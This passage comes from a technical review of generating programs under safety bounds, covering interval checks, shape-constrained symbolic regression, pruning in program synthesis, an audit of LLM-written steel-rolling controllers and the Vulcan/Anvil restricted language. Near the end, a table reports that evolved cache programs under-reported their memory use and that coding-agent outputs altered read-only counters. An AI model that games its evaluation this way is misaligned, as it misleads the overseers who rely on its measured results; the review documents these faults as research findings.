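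Training is slower because a rejected formula still occupies a place in the population but almost never becomes a parent, so the search effectively works with fewer than 200 formulas. Selection did not substantially reduce the share of invalid formulas over 250 generations, because mutation and crossover kept producing new ones. For example, with x in [0, 1], 1/(x + 1) and x − 0.5 are both valid, but a mutation that replaces x + 1 with x − 0.5 produces the invalid formula 1/(x − 0.5).

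Dick's remedy was to make the search operators use intervals. When the search builds a new formula, it creates the inner expressions first, computes their intervals, and only then chooses an operation that is valid for them. After a mutation or crossover, it recomputes the interval of the operation just above the changed part. If that interval is undefined, the search tries other operations in random order until one works. In the example, it might turn the division into an addition. It then continues up to the top of the formula. It rejects the formula only if no operation works.

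On most of eight further problems, these operators made the search fit the training data faster than interval checks alone, and on six of them about as fast as protected operators. They also worked on 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴). An interval check rejects that formula as written because the input ranges contain zero, so the search must have found a different formula that approximates it. This suggests that much of the slowdown from checking comes from discarding failed candidates instead of repairing them.

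Some runs on x^y without checks found e^(y ln x), which is exact except at x = 0, where the logarithm is undefined. The interval check correctly rejects this formula when the input range for x includes zero, because the program would fail on a permitted input. If the range starts at 0.001 instead, the intervals are about [−6.9, 0] for ln x and [0.001, 1] for the result, and the formula passes. Whether it passes therefore depends on the input ranges, which the search estimated from the training data in six of Dick's eight problems.

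Estimating input ranges from the training data caused failures on new data. In a set of ozone measurements, the training samples missed a substantial part of the test range, so formulas the checker had shown to be valid on one range received inputs from outside it. Extreme errors appeared on this problem and two others even with interval-aware operators. The extreme errors disappeared when Dick repeated the four most troublesome problems with ranges from earlier work or from the complete data. A user with a new system has no complete data, so the ranges have to come from knowledge of the system, such as the limits of a sensor.

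### Bounds on slopes as well as outputs

In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) required formulas to have no asymptotes and also to satisfy known bounds on their output and slope. An engineer may know that a quantity is never negative, which bounds the output, or that friction falls as temperature rises, which bounds the slope. To check that f never decreases as x₁ rises, the system derives the formula for ∂f/∂x₁ and uses intervals to test whether it is at least zero over all the input ranges. The researchers hoped this extra knowledge would also make the formulas more accurate.

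The dependency problem also affects interval checks on slopes. For example, the slope of f(x) = x³ − x² + x is 3x² − 2x + 1, which is never below 2/3, so the function always rises. On [0, 1], however, interval arithmetic bounds the slope by [0, 3] − [0, 2] + 1 = [−1, 4], so the search rejects a formula that meets the constraint. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and 0.75 would be enough to prove that the formula meets it, but the system did not subdivide the range.

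Kronberger and colleagues tried two ways of handling a failed check. The first, tree-based genetic programming with a single population of 1,000 formulas, gave a failed formula the same score as a constant prediction, the worst score possible. The second kept two populations. Formulas that passed the check competed on accuracy, while those that failed competed on how little they violated the constraints. Children of either population joined whichever one they qualified for, so a formula that narrowly failed could still have a descendant that passed. The two designs are hard to compare directly because the second allowed only weighted sums of simple terms, so a difference in results could come from the form of the formulas instead of the number of populations.

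The test set had 19 synthetic problems, taken from fluid dynamics and physics textbooks, and four from real measurements. Each synthetic problem had 100 training points and came in two versions, with and without a little noise, so there were 42 cases in all. Each search ran 30 times on each case. The team evaluated the final formulas at a million random points to look for violations.

Except on the easiest problems, where the search could rediscover the original formula, no method met the constraints in every run unless it used them during the search. Most runs that used the constraints met them, but the results were usually less accurate on both training data and new data. Test error was lower without constraints in 27 of the 42 cases for ordinary genetic programming, and in 32 for a version that also fitted the numerical constants. The table shows the median test errors for the real measurements,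 as a percentage of the squared error of predicting the average.

| Data | Tree search, without → with constraints | Sums of terms, without → with (two populations) | Polynomials with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static friction | 7.22 → 9.98 | 4.46 → 11.83 | 1.77 |
| Dynamic friction | 8.28 → 12.53 | 4.35 → 35.90 | 8.07 |
| Stress in hot aluminium | 8.36 → 34.05 | invalid → 68.16 | 19.46 |
| Cars | 75.18 → 76.86 | 75.06 → 76.64 | 73.83 |

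Constraints can only remove formulas from the search, so a somewhat worse fit to the training data is expected. On new data, correct constraints should help because they add true information. Kronberger and colleagues suggest three reasons why they did not: the search converged more slowly, the population lost diversity, and wide intervals caused valid formulas to be rejected. Their experiments don't separate these effects.

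The last column of the table suggests that the constraints themselves don't always cause the loss of accuracy. The method in that column fits a polynomial and requires certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can never be negative. The constraints therefore hold by construction, without generating and rejecting candidates. On static friction this method beat every unconstrained method in the study, and across all the problems it was the most accurate of the constrained methods. However, its polynomials can be large. With five input variables and degree eight, a polynomial can have 1,287 terms, while the tree search allowed at most 50 nodes. On the aluminium data even this method did worse than the unconstrained tree search, so the constraints, or the limits of polynomials, did reduce accuracy there.

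The checks also raised running times about fivefold for the tree search and doubled them for the sums of terms. Part of the extra time went into deriving a slope formula for every candidate, which a check on output bounds alone doesn't need. According to *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (Haider, de Franca and colleagues, 2021), evaluating a formula with intervals takes only slightly more computation than evaluating it at one data point. With 100 training points, that adds little to the computation needed for scoring.

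### Rejection or penalty

Haider and colleagues, who include members of the same team, replaced the all-or-nothing verdict with a measure of how badly a formula fails. If the computed interval is [a, b] and the declared bounds are l and u, the penalty is

|min(a − l, 0)| + |max(b − u, 0)|,

which is the distance by which the interval sticks out below and above. The search then treats accuracy and each penalty as separate goals, and keeps formulas that offer different compromises among them.

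The penalty uses the computed interval rather than the true range, so it also affects which form of a formula the search favours. For example, the function x(1 − x) on [0, 1], with declared bounds [0, 0.25], has a penalty of 0.75 in that form. Written as x − x², it has a penalty of 1.75, and as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², with squaring as one operation, it has none. All three forms are equally accurate, but the penalty makes the search favour the last, whose bounds a checker can prove.

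The experiments used 13 physics formulas at four levels of noise. The table compares rejection and penalties, each against ordinary genetic programming without constraints, using the median errors that Haider and colleagues report. It counts the problems on which the constrained method was better, equal or worse. NSGA-II and MOEA/D are two standard algorithms for searches with several goals.

| Method | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 100% noise |
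|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 0 / 3 / 10 | 7 / 0 / 6 | 8 / 0 / 5 | 6 / 0 / 7 |
| Penalty, NSGA-II | 7 / 4 / 2 | 11 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 0 / 3 |
| Penalty, MOEA/D | 2 / 4 / 7 | 2 / 0 / 11 | 2 / 1 / 10 | 5 / 0 / 8 |

Plain rejection never helped on clean data and made little consistent difference on noisy data. NSGA-II did better than the unconstrained search at every noise level. On one physics formula without noise, the median error was 11% without constraints, 72% with rejection and 7% with NSGA-II. MOEA/D used the same penalties but mostly did worse than the unconstrained search, so penalties alone cannot explain NSGA-II's success. Haider and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between NSGA-II and the best unconstrained method, which also fitted its numerical constants.

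A penalty also lets a formula survive after failing a check, so a guarantee requires a separate check of the final formula. Haider and colleagues tested their formulas at 100,000 random points and found violations in at most 1.6% of those from the two penalty methods, compared with 42% to 94% of those from the unconstrained searches. These figures are encouraging, but random sampling can't prove that a formula has no violations.

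With rejection, there were no sampled violations at any noise level, except in a version that fitted its constants. That version used the same interval check, but up to 12.2% of its formulas produced violations because it rescaled each formula after the check. Any change to a program after it passes, even to a single constant, calls for a new check.

Constraints helped less than hoped outside the range of the training data. On 16 such problems without noise, the best constrained method did worse than the best unconstrained one on 12 and never did better. At the highest noise level, it did better on 10 and worse on 6. The effect varied widely between problems. Rejection cut the error of ordinary genetic programming from 47% to 4% for one function, but raised it from 28% to 266% for another.

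### Samples, intervals and counterexamples

All these searches use what researchers call a pessimistic check, which is sound but incomplete. An optimistic check tests the constraint at a finite number of points and accepts a formula if it finds no violation. It never rejects a valid formula, but it accepts some invalid ones. It also needs many more points as the number of inputs grows.

Haider, De França and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing optimistic and pessimistic constraint evaluation in shape-constrained symbolic regression*, found that sampling worked better for predictions outside the training range, while intervals worked better with very noisy data. However, only the pessimistic interval check can guarantee the bounds. One could search with samples and prove the bounds at the end, but the search might then finish with formulas whose bounds no interval check can prove.

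A third approach uses an SMT solver to choose test points. Błądek and Krawiec (2019), in *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints*, start with the measured data as tests. When a formula passes enough of the tests, the solver looks for a counterexample to the constraints, and any it finds becomes a test for every later formula. The added tests therefore accumulate where earlier formulas violated the constraints.

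Błądek and Krawiec tried this on the law of gravity and on the formulas for two and three electrical resistors in parallel. They combined these with various constraints to make 15 tasks, and gave each run 3, 5 or 10 noisy measurements and half an hour. With the looser of two error limits, ordinary genetic programming found a formula that fitted the data and met the constraints in 2% to 5% of runs. The solver-based search succeeded in 15% to 19% of runs, and a variant that also used each constraint as a test when choosing parents succeeded in 26% to 29%.

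The result was weaker than the average on the one task whose only constraint was an output bound, which required that the force of gravity never be negative. Over 75 runs with the looser limit, ordinary genetic programming succeeded 6 times, the solver-based search 5 times and its variant 6 times. Every formula from the variant met the bound, compared with 11 of the 75 from ordinary genetic programming, but few of them also fitted the data. About half of the successful gravity formulas across all the tasks returned 0, which satisfies the bound and was within the error limit because the force is so small. An output bound alone gives a search little guidance, because a constant can satisfy it.

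The solver also limited the search to formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, because solvers of the time did not support functions such as sines and exponentials. Interval checks handle such functions easily.

### Discarding a whole family at once

The searches described so far check finished programs. Other systems build a program from the top down, starting with a partial program with gaps the search has yet to fill. An interval for a gap can cover everything that any filling could produce, so one check can accept or reject every program the search could make from that partial program.

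Suppose the declared bounds are [0, 40] and the partial program is 50 + max(0, □), where □ is the gap the search has yet to fill. Whatever the gap returns, max(0, □) is at least 0, so the output is at least 50. No filling can meet the bounds, so the search can discard every program of this form. If the partial program is instead min(40, max(0, □)), the output lies in [0, 40] for every filling that returns a number, so the analysis can establish the bounds before the search fills the gap.

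If a checker accepts only finished programs proven to stay within their bounds, a loose interval can make it reject a good one. A search that discards a partial program only when no way of filling it in can work never loses a solution this way, though a loose interval can make it waste time on partial programs that cannot be completed successfully. This is a good reason to expect fewer side effects from pruning than from rejecting finished formulas.

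Johnson and colleagues' tool, Moito, fits this expectation. It looks for programs that reproduce given examples. If an example requires x to change from 5 to 7, Moito can discard every program that begins by setting x to 0 and then changes only y. It also uses the rules for filling a gap in a program to work out which values the gap can produce. If those rules allow only 0, or 1 plus another such number, the gap's value lies in [0, +∞) rather than (−∞, +∞).

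Johnson and colleagues compared Moito with a search that tried programs in order without pruning. The 430 tasks included regular expressions, logical formulas and short programs. Moito, running two versions in parallel, solved 241 of them, including all 217 that the plain search solved. Of those 217 tasks, Moito was at least 15% faster on 58 and at least 15% slower on 48. It examined fewer than half as many programs on three quarters of the tasks, but checking every partial program sometimes took more time than the pruning saved.

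Pruning works poorly when the gap could have any value, because the output usually could too. Yoon, Lee and Yi (2023), in *Inductive Program Synthesis via Iterative Forward-Backward Abstract Interpretation*, deal with this by also reasoning backwards from the required output. If □ + 3 must lie in [0, 10], then the gap □ must lie in [−3, 7], and the search can skip any filling outside that range. Their tool, Simba, alternates forward and backward steps until neither narrows the possibilities further.

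Simba works on strings of bits and records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. Suppose the input x is 1011, the required output is 0011, and the partial program takes the exclusive-or of a gap, □, and x, then shifts the result one place to the right. Before the shift, the result must have been 0110 or 0111, so □ must produce 1101 or 1100. x + 1 fits because it gives 1100, while x itself and the constant 1 do not fit.

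To measure what each direction contributed, Yoon and colleagues ran four versions on 1,125 tasks with a limit of one hour each.

| Version | Tasks solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 1,039 | 71.5 |
| Forward analysis only | 1,039 | 70.5 |
| Forward and backward analysis | 1,097 | 18.4 |
| SMT solver | 1,030 | 170.8 |

Forward analysis alone gained almost nothing. With backward analysis, Simba solved 58 more tasks and took about a quarter of the time. The solver gave more exact answers but took too long. On one task it spent 49 of the 52 seconds discarding 1,091 partial programs, while Simba discarded 1,127 in 0.06 seconds. Simba's analysis is slower with more examples because it is repeated for each one. On a separate set of 750 tasks with up to 1,000 examples, an older tool called Duet solved 646 and Simba solved 619.

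Bounds can also guide a search towards the best program rather than just a correct one. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani, 2024) computes an interval that contains the score of every possible completion of a partial program. The search always continues with the partial program with the highest upper limit. It can stop once it finds a complete program whose score matches the highest remaining limit.

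Their example is a program that decides from the distance between two mice whether one is sniffing the other. It answers yes if the distance is at most some threshold between 0 and 100. The data contain two frames, one with distance 101 labeled "no" and one with distance 65 labeled "yes". For thresholds in [0, 50], the program gets the first frame right and the second wrong, so its accuracy is exactly 1/2. For [50, 100], the accuracy lies in [1/2, 1], so the search splits that range next. Every threshold in [75, 100] gets both frames right, so the search can stop without looking further at the thresholds below 75.

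The dependency problem affects scores too. The common F1 score is 2T/(T + F + P), where T counts correct "yes" answers, F counts wrong ones and P is the number of frames whose true label is "yes". Because T occurs twice, plain intervals can give an upper limit of 2, although the score never exceeds 1. Mell and colleagues found this version too loose to be useful. They rewrite it as 2r/(r + 1), with r = T/(F + P). This function always rises with r, so its values at the two ends of r's interval give tight limits.

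On 12,404 recordings of mice, the method found a program that detects sniffing with an F1 score of 0.53 within ten minutes and proved that no program in its search space could do better. A search that ignored the limits reached 0.50 in the same time and could not rule out a perfect score. Results were weaker on 17 queries about videos of mice and traffic. On at least eight of them, the upper limit after ten minutes was still 1, the highest possible F1 score, although the method had usually found a better program than the search it was compared with.

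Moito, Simba and the method of Mell and colleagues compute their intervals for particular example inputs, so their pruning doesn't prove that a finished program stays within its bounds on other inputs. A search for bounded programs could apply the same reasoning to whole input ranges, but it would have to discard a family of programs only when every program in it breaks the bounds on some permitted input. An output interval that extends beyond the bounds doesn't prove this, because some program in the family might still stay within them.

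## What did an audit of 174 generated controllers prove?

The systems in the last section checked candidates during the search. Siboni and colleagues instead searched for steel-rolling controllers using only simulated performance as a guide, then audited the 174 programs the search had produced.

### The controllers and the search

A controller chooses a height reduction, a waiting time and a velocity for each pass through the rollers. It reads ten numbers: the current and target values of the slab's thickness, grain size and temperature, the rolling force and torque, the largest height reduction allowed in one pass, and the number of passes so far. The simulator ignores height reductions below 1 mm and ends the job when the slab reaches its target thickness or after 25 passes.

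The controller also receives a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which actions are physically possible. For the height reduction, the mask has 501 entries, numbered from 0 to 500 in tenths of a millimetre. Entry i is 1 exactly when

i/10 ≤ min(limit, 0.7 × thickness, thickness − target).

For a 20 mm slab with a 10 mm target and a limit of 30 mm, the three terms are 30, 14 and 10, so the mask allows reductions of up to 10 mm.

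In each round of the search, the language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 49 of the 52 main runs) proposed three strategies in words, chose one and wrote it as a Python function. If the code crashed, the model had up to three attempts to repair it. The function then controlled eight simulated jobs, and the model received each job's reward, broken down into components. It used these figures to revise the program or, after several rounds without improvement, to try a different design.

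The reward subtracts 5 points for every pass and adds points for accurate grain size and temperature and using the mill's capacity. The best program averaged 55.5 on the eight jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

### The audit and its results

The audit has five layers:

1. The tool applies 29 checks to the program's syntax, looking for faults such as missing return values, file access and unguarded divisions.
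2. It runs interval analysis to test whether the three outputs stay within their ranges.
3. It takes 11 specifications from a catalogue written for rolling. Three concern safety: the reduction must not take the slab below its target thickness, exceed the mill's limit or be negative.
4. It translates the program into constraints for the solver Z3 and asks for an input that violates a specification.
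5. It runs the program on 207 inputs, of which 200 are random and 7 are chosen edge cases, to test whatever Z3 could not settle. Programmers call this property-based testing.

| Property | Method | Result for the 174 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Height reduction stays between 0 and 50 mm | Interval analysis | Confirmed for 45%, unknown for 55% |
| Reduction never takes the slab below its target | Z3 | Proved for all |
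| Reduction never exceeds the mill's limit | Z3 | Proved for all |
| Reduction is never negative | Z3 | Proved for all |
| Thicker slabs get larger reductions | Tests only | 7% violated it |
| Smaller grains get longer waits | Z3, then tests | Proved for 98, left to tests for 76 |
| Higher force gets lower velocity | Z3, then tests | Proved or refuted for 47, left to tests for 127 |

The first four rows seem to conflict. The mill's limit is at most 50 mm in the audited input ranges, so a reduction that is never negative and never exceeds the limit must lie between 0 and 50 mm. Z3 therefore appears to have proved this bound for every program, although interval analysis failed to confirm it for more than half of them.

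### Why interval analysis left so much open

Plain interval analysis puts the thickness still to remove at [−10, 105], because it includes slabs already thinner than their target. If a program requests half of this amount, the computed request is [−5, 52.5], which extends past the permitted range at both ends. The lower end is an artefact that Miné's octagons would remove. The upper end can occur, because a 110 mm slab with a 5 mm target gives a request of 52.5.

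A value like 52.5 need not reach the output, because all 174 programs take their final height reduction from the mask. Some list the permitted entries and pick one, while others find the entry closest to a desired value. A position in a list of 501 entries must lie between 0 and 500, but the analyser can't confirm this because it has rules for arithmetic, clipping, rounding and branches but not for searches through arrays. This missing rule probably explains most of the 55%. If a program ends by clipping its answer to the range from 0 to 500, the analyser can confirm the bound whatever the earlier code does. The percentage may therefore depend more on how the language model writes code than on how often the outputs are out of range.

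When the tool can't confirm a bound, it records a warning and keeps the program. It also warned of unguarded divisions in 45% of the programs. Every finding in the final audit was a warning, so no program failed.

### What Z3 proved about the mask

Z3 avoids the array altogether. The permitted entries form an unbroken run from 0 up to some last entry m, so the tool replaces the 501 entries with the single number m. For the first safety property, Z3 then has to show that every entry i from 0 to m satisfies i/10 ≤ thickness − target. This follows directly from the definition of the mask:

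i/10 ≤ min(limit, 0.7 × thickness, thickness − target) ≤ thickness − target.

The second property follows in the same way from the first term of the minimum, and the third follows because the entries start at 0.

This argument does not involve the controller, so the safety result is a single fact about the mask. It applies to all 174 programs provided that each one returns a permitted entry. The rule that thicker slabs get larger reductions does depend on which entry the program chooses. For that rule, the translator failed on all 174 programs because it could not follow the code that makes the choice.

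Two parts of the audit support that condition without proving it. The syntax checks look for code that reads the mask, and the tests check that the chosen entry is permitted. A fault that affects 1% of inputs goes undetected in 200 random tests about 13% of the time, and one that affects 0.1% goes undetected about 82% of the time. During the search, the condition held because the evaluator clipped every action to its range and enforced the mask before each pass. These steps guarantee the three safety properties, but they would do so even for a program that returned random numbers. A steel mill that installed one of these controllers without the enforcement code would lose the guarantee.

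Siboni and colleagues describe their proofs as establishing partial correctness, meaning the proofs apply only when the program returns normally. The tests, rather than the proofs, cover exceptions, array indexing and the output bounds. The proofs also concern ideal arithmetic, since Z3's built-in integers and reals are mathematical numbers, as Microsoft's *Arithmetic* explains.

Some of the audited inputs make the safety properties impossible to satisfy. With a thickness of 5 mm and a target of 15 mm, for example, the reduction would have to be at least 0 and at most −10 mm. The mask permits no entries in that case, so any claim about all permitted entries is true only because there are none. Unless the Z3 encoding excludes such slabs, as the random tests do, the proof is vacuous for those inputs.

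Kupferman (2006), in *Sanity checks in formal verification*, discusses why engineers should suspect an error even when a verifier reports success. When verification fails, the tool usually provides a counterexample that someone can inspect, but when it succeeds, most tools give no further information. One remedy is to change something that should affect the verdict and see whether it does. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), which has language models turn eligibility rules into verified programs, alters the encoded conditions and marks a specification as inadequate if it does not adequately distinguish the altered versions. Such a check would expose the gap in the rolling audit, because the argument about the mask would still hold if the code that chooses the height reduction were replaced with any other code.

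### Errors in the audit tool

Auditing 174 programs also tested the tool, and Siboni and colleagues fixed five defects before producing their final results. Four of them caused false alarms or crashes:

- The test masks for waiting time and velocity were one entry too short, so the tool wrongly accused 11 programs that used the last entry of violating the safety specifications.
- The same masks allowed a waiting time and a velocity of 0, which the real mask blocks. Another 11 programs, which pick the smallest permitted value, therefore seemed to return actions that were out of range.
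- The interval analyser crashed on two programs when it tried to round an infinite bound to a whole number.
- The tester crashed on the hand-written controller, which returns its height reduction as a decimal number.

The fifth defect made the checker unsound. When the Z3 translator could not translate an assignment, it kept the variable's earlier value. For example, a program might first set the reduction to 0 and then call a helper function to choose an entry from the mask. The translator would skip the call, so the tool would analyse a program that always returns 0. To test whether thicker slabs get larger reductions, the tool translates the program twice, with identical inputs except for the thickness, and uses Z3 to search for a case in which the thicker slab gets the smaller reduction. Because both reductions were always 0 in the faulty translation, Z3 found no such case and the tool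 reported a proof.

The best controller had such a proof, although the property is false for it. With a target of 5 mm and a limit of 20 mm, it takes 2.0 mm off a slab 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm off one 7.05 mm thick. The translator also skipped any branch whose condition it could not translate, including any return statement inside the branch. Because of these errors, the tool had reported the property as proved for 63 programs and refuted for 45. With the errors corrected, Z3 neither proves nor refutes the property for any of the 174 programs, so only the tests check it.

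A separate mistake affected the rule that smaller grains get longer waits. The encoded rule compared a fixed formula with itself and never used the controller's output, so it was true of every program and the tool proved it for all 174. The corrected encoding compares two translations of the waiting time, and with it the tool proves the rule for 98. An earlier version of the paper listed five specifications as proved for the best controller, but the current version lists only the three that follow from the mask.

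The false alarms were easier to notice than false proofs, because someone could run the flagged program and see that it behaved properly. A false proof gives nobody a reason to look further. *A Formal Semantics for Java Symbolic Evaluation using Large-Block Encoding* (2026) reports that such errors can stay hidden for years even in tools with strong records, and describes one that was found only when the researchers tried and failed to prove the tool's method correct. The scoring of SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, reflects this difference. A tool loses 32 points for calling an unsafe program safe and 16 for calling a safe program unsafe.

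### The slab that stopped at 5.400015 mm

Siboni and colleagues also tried their controllers on 42 jobs outside the conditions used in the search. In one job, the best controller brought the slab down to 5.400015 mm, then kept requesting a reduction of less than 1 mm. The simulator ignored these requests, so the slab stayed at the same thickness.

The drop from 2.0 mm to 0.7 mm in the earlier example has the same cause. At 7.00 mm, the controller applies a finishing rule that removes everything that is left. At 7.05 mm, that rule no longer applies, so the controller uses the formula for earlier passes, thickness × (1 − e^(−s)). With s = 0.1, this gives 0.67 mm, which rounds to 0.7 mm.

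These figures fit a finishing rule that applies only if the remaining thickness is no greater than the largest reduction in the mask. The mask has steps of 0.1 mm, so when 2.05 mm remains, its largest entry is 2.0 mm and the rule does not apply. For a slab at 5.400015 mm with a target in whole millimetres, the remainder would exceed the largest entry by 0.000015 mm. The formula would then output about 0.5 mm on each pass.

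Each of these requests satisfies all three safety properties. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A controller that always requests 0 mm would satisfy the three that Z3 proved. None of the 11 specifications in the catalogue requires the slab to ever reach its target.

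Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a requirement that the controller request at least 1 mm whenever a slab has 1 mm or more left to lose and the mask permits a reduction of that size. This is an output bound whose lower end depends on the input, so in principle a static check can handle it. The request for 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm would violate the requirement, and every input in that example lies within the audited ranges.

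The mask alone cannot prove this rule because it also permits a reduction of 0, although they expect the single-number version of the mask to be enough to check this rule too. To prove it, the translator would have to follow the code that chooses the entry, which it currently cannot do for any of the 174 programs.

Proving progress also takes a different kind of argument from proving safety. Alpern and Schneider associate liveness with well-foundedness, which here means finding a quantity that cannot keep falling forever. If every pass removes at least 1 mm, a slab with 105 mm to lose comes within 1 mm of its target after at most 105 passes. The simulator allows only 25 passes, and removing 105 mm in that many would require an average of 4.2 mm per pass, so even the proposed rule would not guarantee that a job finishes in time.

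A stalled slab uses all 25 passes and loses 5 points for each. On the six jobs with targets of 2 to 4 mm, the best single controller from the main runs averaged −17.2 points, while the hand-written one averaged 33.1. Simulating each job with four complementary controllers and keeping the best result raised the average to 49.1. This helps if the simulator is accurate, but it proves nothing about a job that nobody has simulated.

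### Inputs outside the audited ranges

Of the 42 new jobs, 28 were designed to fall outside the audited ranges: slabs thicker than 110 mm, targets below 5 mm or above 15 mm, and mills with limits below 20 mm or above 50 mm. In five episodes, controllers from one run stopped with an exception because the mill's limit was 60 mm and they looked for an entry past the end of a list that stops at 50 mm. Siboni and colleagues left these episodes out of the averages. The proofs would not have ruled out such a crash even inside the ranges, since they cover only executions that return normally.

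A controller can also leave the audited ranges through its own actions. On a grid of 81 jobs similar to those used in the search, the best controller exceeded the mill's force limit twice and its torque limit 11 times. The hand-written controller exceeded the force limit three times and the torque limit once, but its average reward was lower, at 46.7 against 60.9. The reward penalises these violations without forbidding them, and the specifications cover only the actions a controller chooses, not the resulting force or torque.

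The audit covers forces up to 4,000,000 N, which is also the force limit written into the best controller. If a pass exceeds that limit and the slab needs another pass, the controller's next force reading is outside the audited range, where the audit's results don't apply.

The best controller adjusts its velocity to the last force it read, so it can respond to an overload only on the next pass. Before the first pass there is no reading, so the simulator supplies −100 N. The controller uses its highest velocity whenever the force is below a quarter of the limit, so it starts every slab at that velocity, which is within the declared bounds. Proving a limit on force would require a model of how the steel and the mill respond to each action, which the audit doesn't include.

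### Auditing during the search

The audit is fast enough to filter programs during the search, which Siboni and colleagues propose but have not tried. It took at most 0.24 seconds per program, while a typical search run took 40 minutes for 30 rounds, or 80 seconds per round. Checking every candidate would therefore add less than 1% to the running time.

A filter that rejected only errors would have removed none of the 174 programs, because every finding was a warning. One that required a confirmed height-reduction bound would have removed more than half. Programs with higher rewards had slightly more warnings (rank correlation 0.16), so a strict filter might also discard some of the better controllers.

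*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) checks candidate spacecraft controllers during the search itself. Each candidate consists of numerical settings for a controller of fixed form and for a certificate, a function whose steady decrease shows that the controller works. On the linear problems, such as docking under a speed limit, the checker tests the certificate in exact arithmetic within milliseconds. In one docking experiment, searches that reserved places for certified candidates produced new certified designs in every run. Searches with the same objective and mutations but no reserved places produced none. Jain and colleagues then looked for certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the unchecked search and found them for only 2.

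The rolling audit could succeed after the search because the mask supplied the three safety properties whatever the search did. A docking certificate depends on the controller's own settings, and nothing in the unchecked search favored preserving it. The progress property is more like the docking certificate, because no mask supplies it and the reward on eight jobs did not reveal that it was missing.

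## Can a restricted language rule out unsafe programs in advance?

The rolling audit checked programs that a language model had written in ordinary Python, and the checker could not translate much of that code. An alternative is to make the model write in a smaller language that lacks the dangerous operations, so that every program in it is safe. Engineers call this safety by construction. Vulcan, which Dwivedula and colleagues built to evolve cache and scheduling rules, does this with a language called Anvil.

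### What Anvil guarantees

Anvil resembles C++ but has only single numbers, arithmetic, conditionals, loops with a fixed limit, and built-in functions such as max. It leaves out pointers, arrays, recursion, unbounded loops and heap allocation (requests for extra memory while the program runs). Three guarantees follow:

- Memory safety: without pointers or arrays, a program cannot read or write at a wrong address, or release the same memory twice.
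- Leak freedom: without heap allocation or data that persists between calls, a program cannot take up more and more memory.
- Termination: without recursion or unbounded loops, every call ends.

The compiler rejects any program that contains an excluded construct and translates the others into C. This takes less than a second and needs no proof about the individual program.

A good cache rule usually needs history, such as how often an object is requested, but Anvil programs cannot store it. A C++ library therefore keeps averages, percentiles and counts, and Anvil programs call its functions to read them. The three guarantees hold only if those functions are also memory-safe, free of leaks and certain to finish. Someone has to review the library once instead of reviewing every candidate.

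### Division, overflow and the returned value

The guarantees don't cover division by zero, overflow or the size of the number a program returns. Anvil's compiler passes arithmetic to C unchanged. In C, dividing an integer by zero or overflowing a signed integer has no defined result and may crash the program. Dividing a floating-point number by zero normally gives infinity or NaN ("not a number").

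One of Vulcan's evolved cache rules shows how this could happen. In simplified form, it computes

intensity = count / (last access time − insertion time),

frequency = log₂(count) × 10 × intensity.

Suppose an object has just entered the cache, and the cache counts the insertion as its first access. The count is then 1 and the divisor is 0, so the intensity is infinite. Since log₂(1) is 0, the frequency is zero times infinity, which is NaN. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false, so a cache that sorts objects by such scores could put this one anywhere. The full program has 50 lines and may guard against this case. Vulcan's rule for moving memory pages divides by an average only when the average exceeds 0.001, but Anvil accepts programs with or without such a guard.

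The returned number can also be useless without breaking any guarantee. Dwivedula and colleagues say such programs could set quantities such as processor frequencies and the number of copies of a service to run. An Anvil program that returns −5 as the number of copies is still memory-safe, leaks nothing and terminates.

Vulcan does not include an interval analysis, but a separate one could supply the missing bound, and Anvil's restrictions would make it easier. For example, the evolved rule for renting cloud machines loops over the last 18 readings of whether a cheap machine was available and records the longest run of "yes". After k passes, the current run lies in [0, k], so the longest run lies in [0, 18]. The analysis would require a declared range for each library function, such as [0, 1] for the average of readings that are all 0 or 1. It would not have to handle the array searches that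 the rolling audit's analyser could not analyse.

### How much the restriction costs the search

Dwivedula and colleagues tested how much freedom a search needs by evolving cache rules first without restrictions, then with very tight ones. In the tight version, a standard rule picked eight objects and the evolved code chose which of them to discard. The standard rule was either LRU, which discards the object unused for longest, or FIFO, which discards the one added first. The table shows how much the best program from each search improved on plain FIFO across ten recorded workloads.

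| Search | Improvement over FIFO | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, evolutionary loop | 1.2% to 13.7% | Several programs under-reported their memory use |
| Unrestricted, coding agent | 0.2% to 23% | Four of ten changed read-only counters; one had a double-free bug |
| Choice among eight, picked by LRU | 0.05% to 7.8% | None |
| Choice among eight, picked by FIFO | 0.01% to 0.19% | None |

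The first row gives the results after the researchers corrected the memory figures by hand. The tests missed the double-free bug because the simulator has two functions for removing an object, and the tests called only the one without the bug.

The tight restriction prevented these faults but also removed almost all the benefit of searching. Plain LRU already improves on FIFO by 0.04% to 7.5%, so evolving the final choice added very little. The exact gains from the unrestricted searches are less certain because the paper's appendix gives quite different figures for what seem to be the same experiments. It lists gains of 3% to 5.1% for the evolutionary loop and 36.4% to 46.8% for the agent.

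Vulcan lies between these extremes, because the model writes the whole decision rule but nothing else. The researchers compared it with an unrestricted search on the cloud-rental task, giving each 100 rounds. These are the average savings per job, relative to a simple rule that uses cheap machines whenever it can. The first two are calculated from the ratios the researchers reported.

| Scheduler | Average saving per job |
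|---|---|
| Best hand-written rule | about $1.50 |
| Vulcan without the statistics library | about $2.70 |
| Unrestricted search | $4.31 |
| Vulcan | $7.12 |

Vulcan found a good rule despite the restriction. But without its library of averages and histories, it did worse than the unrestricted search, so its lead probably comes more from the library than from the restriction.

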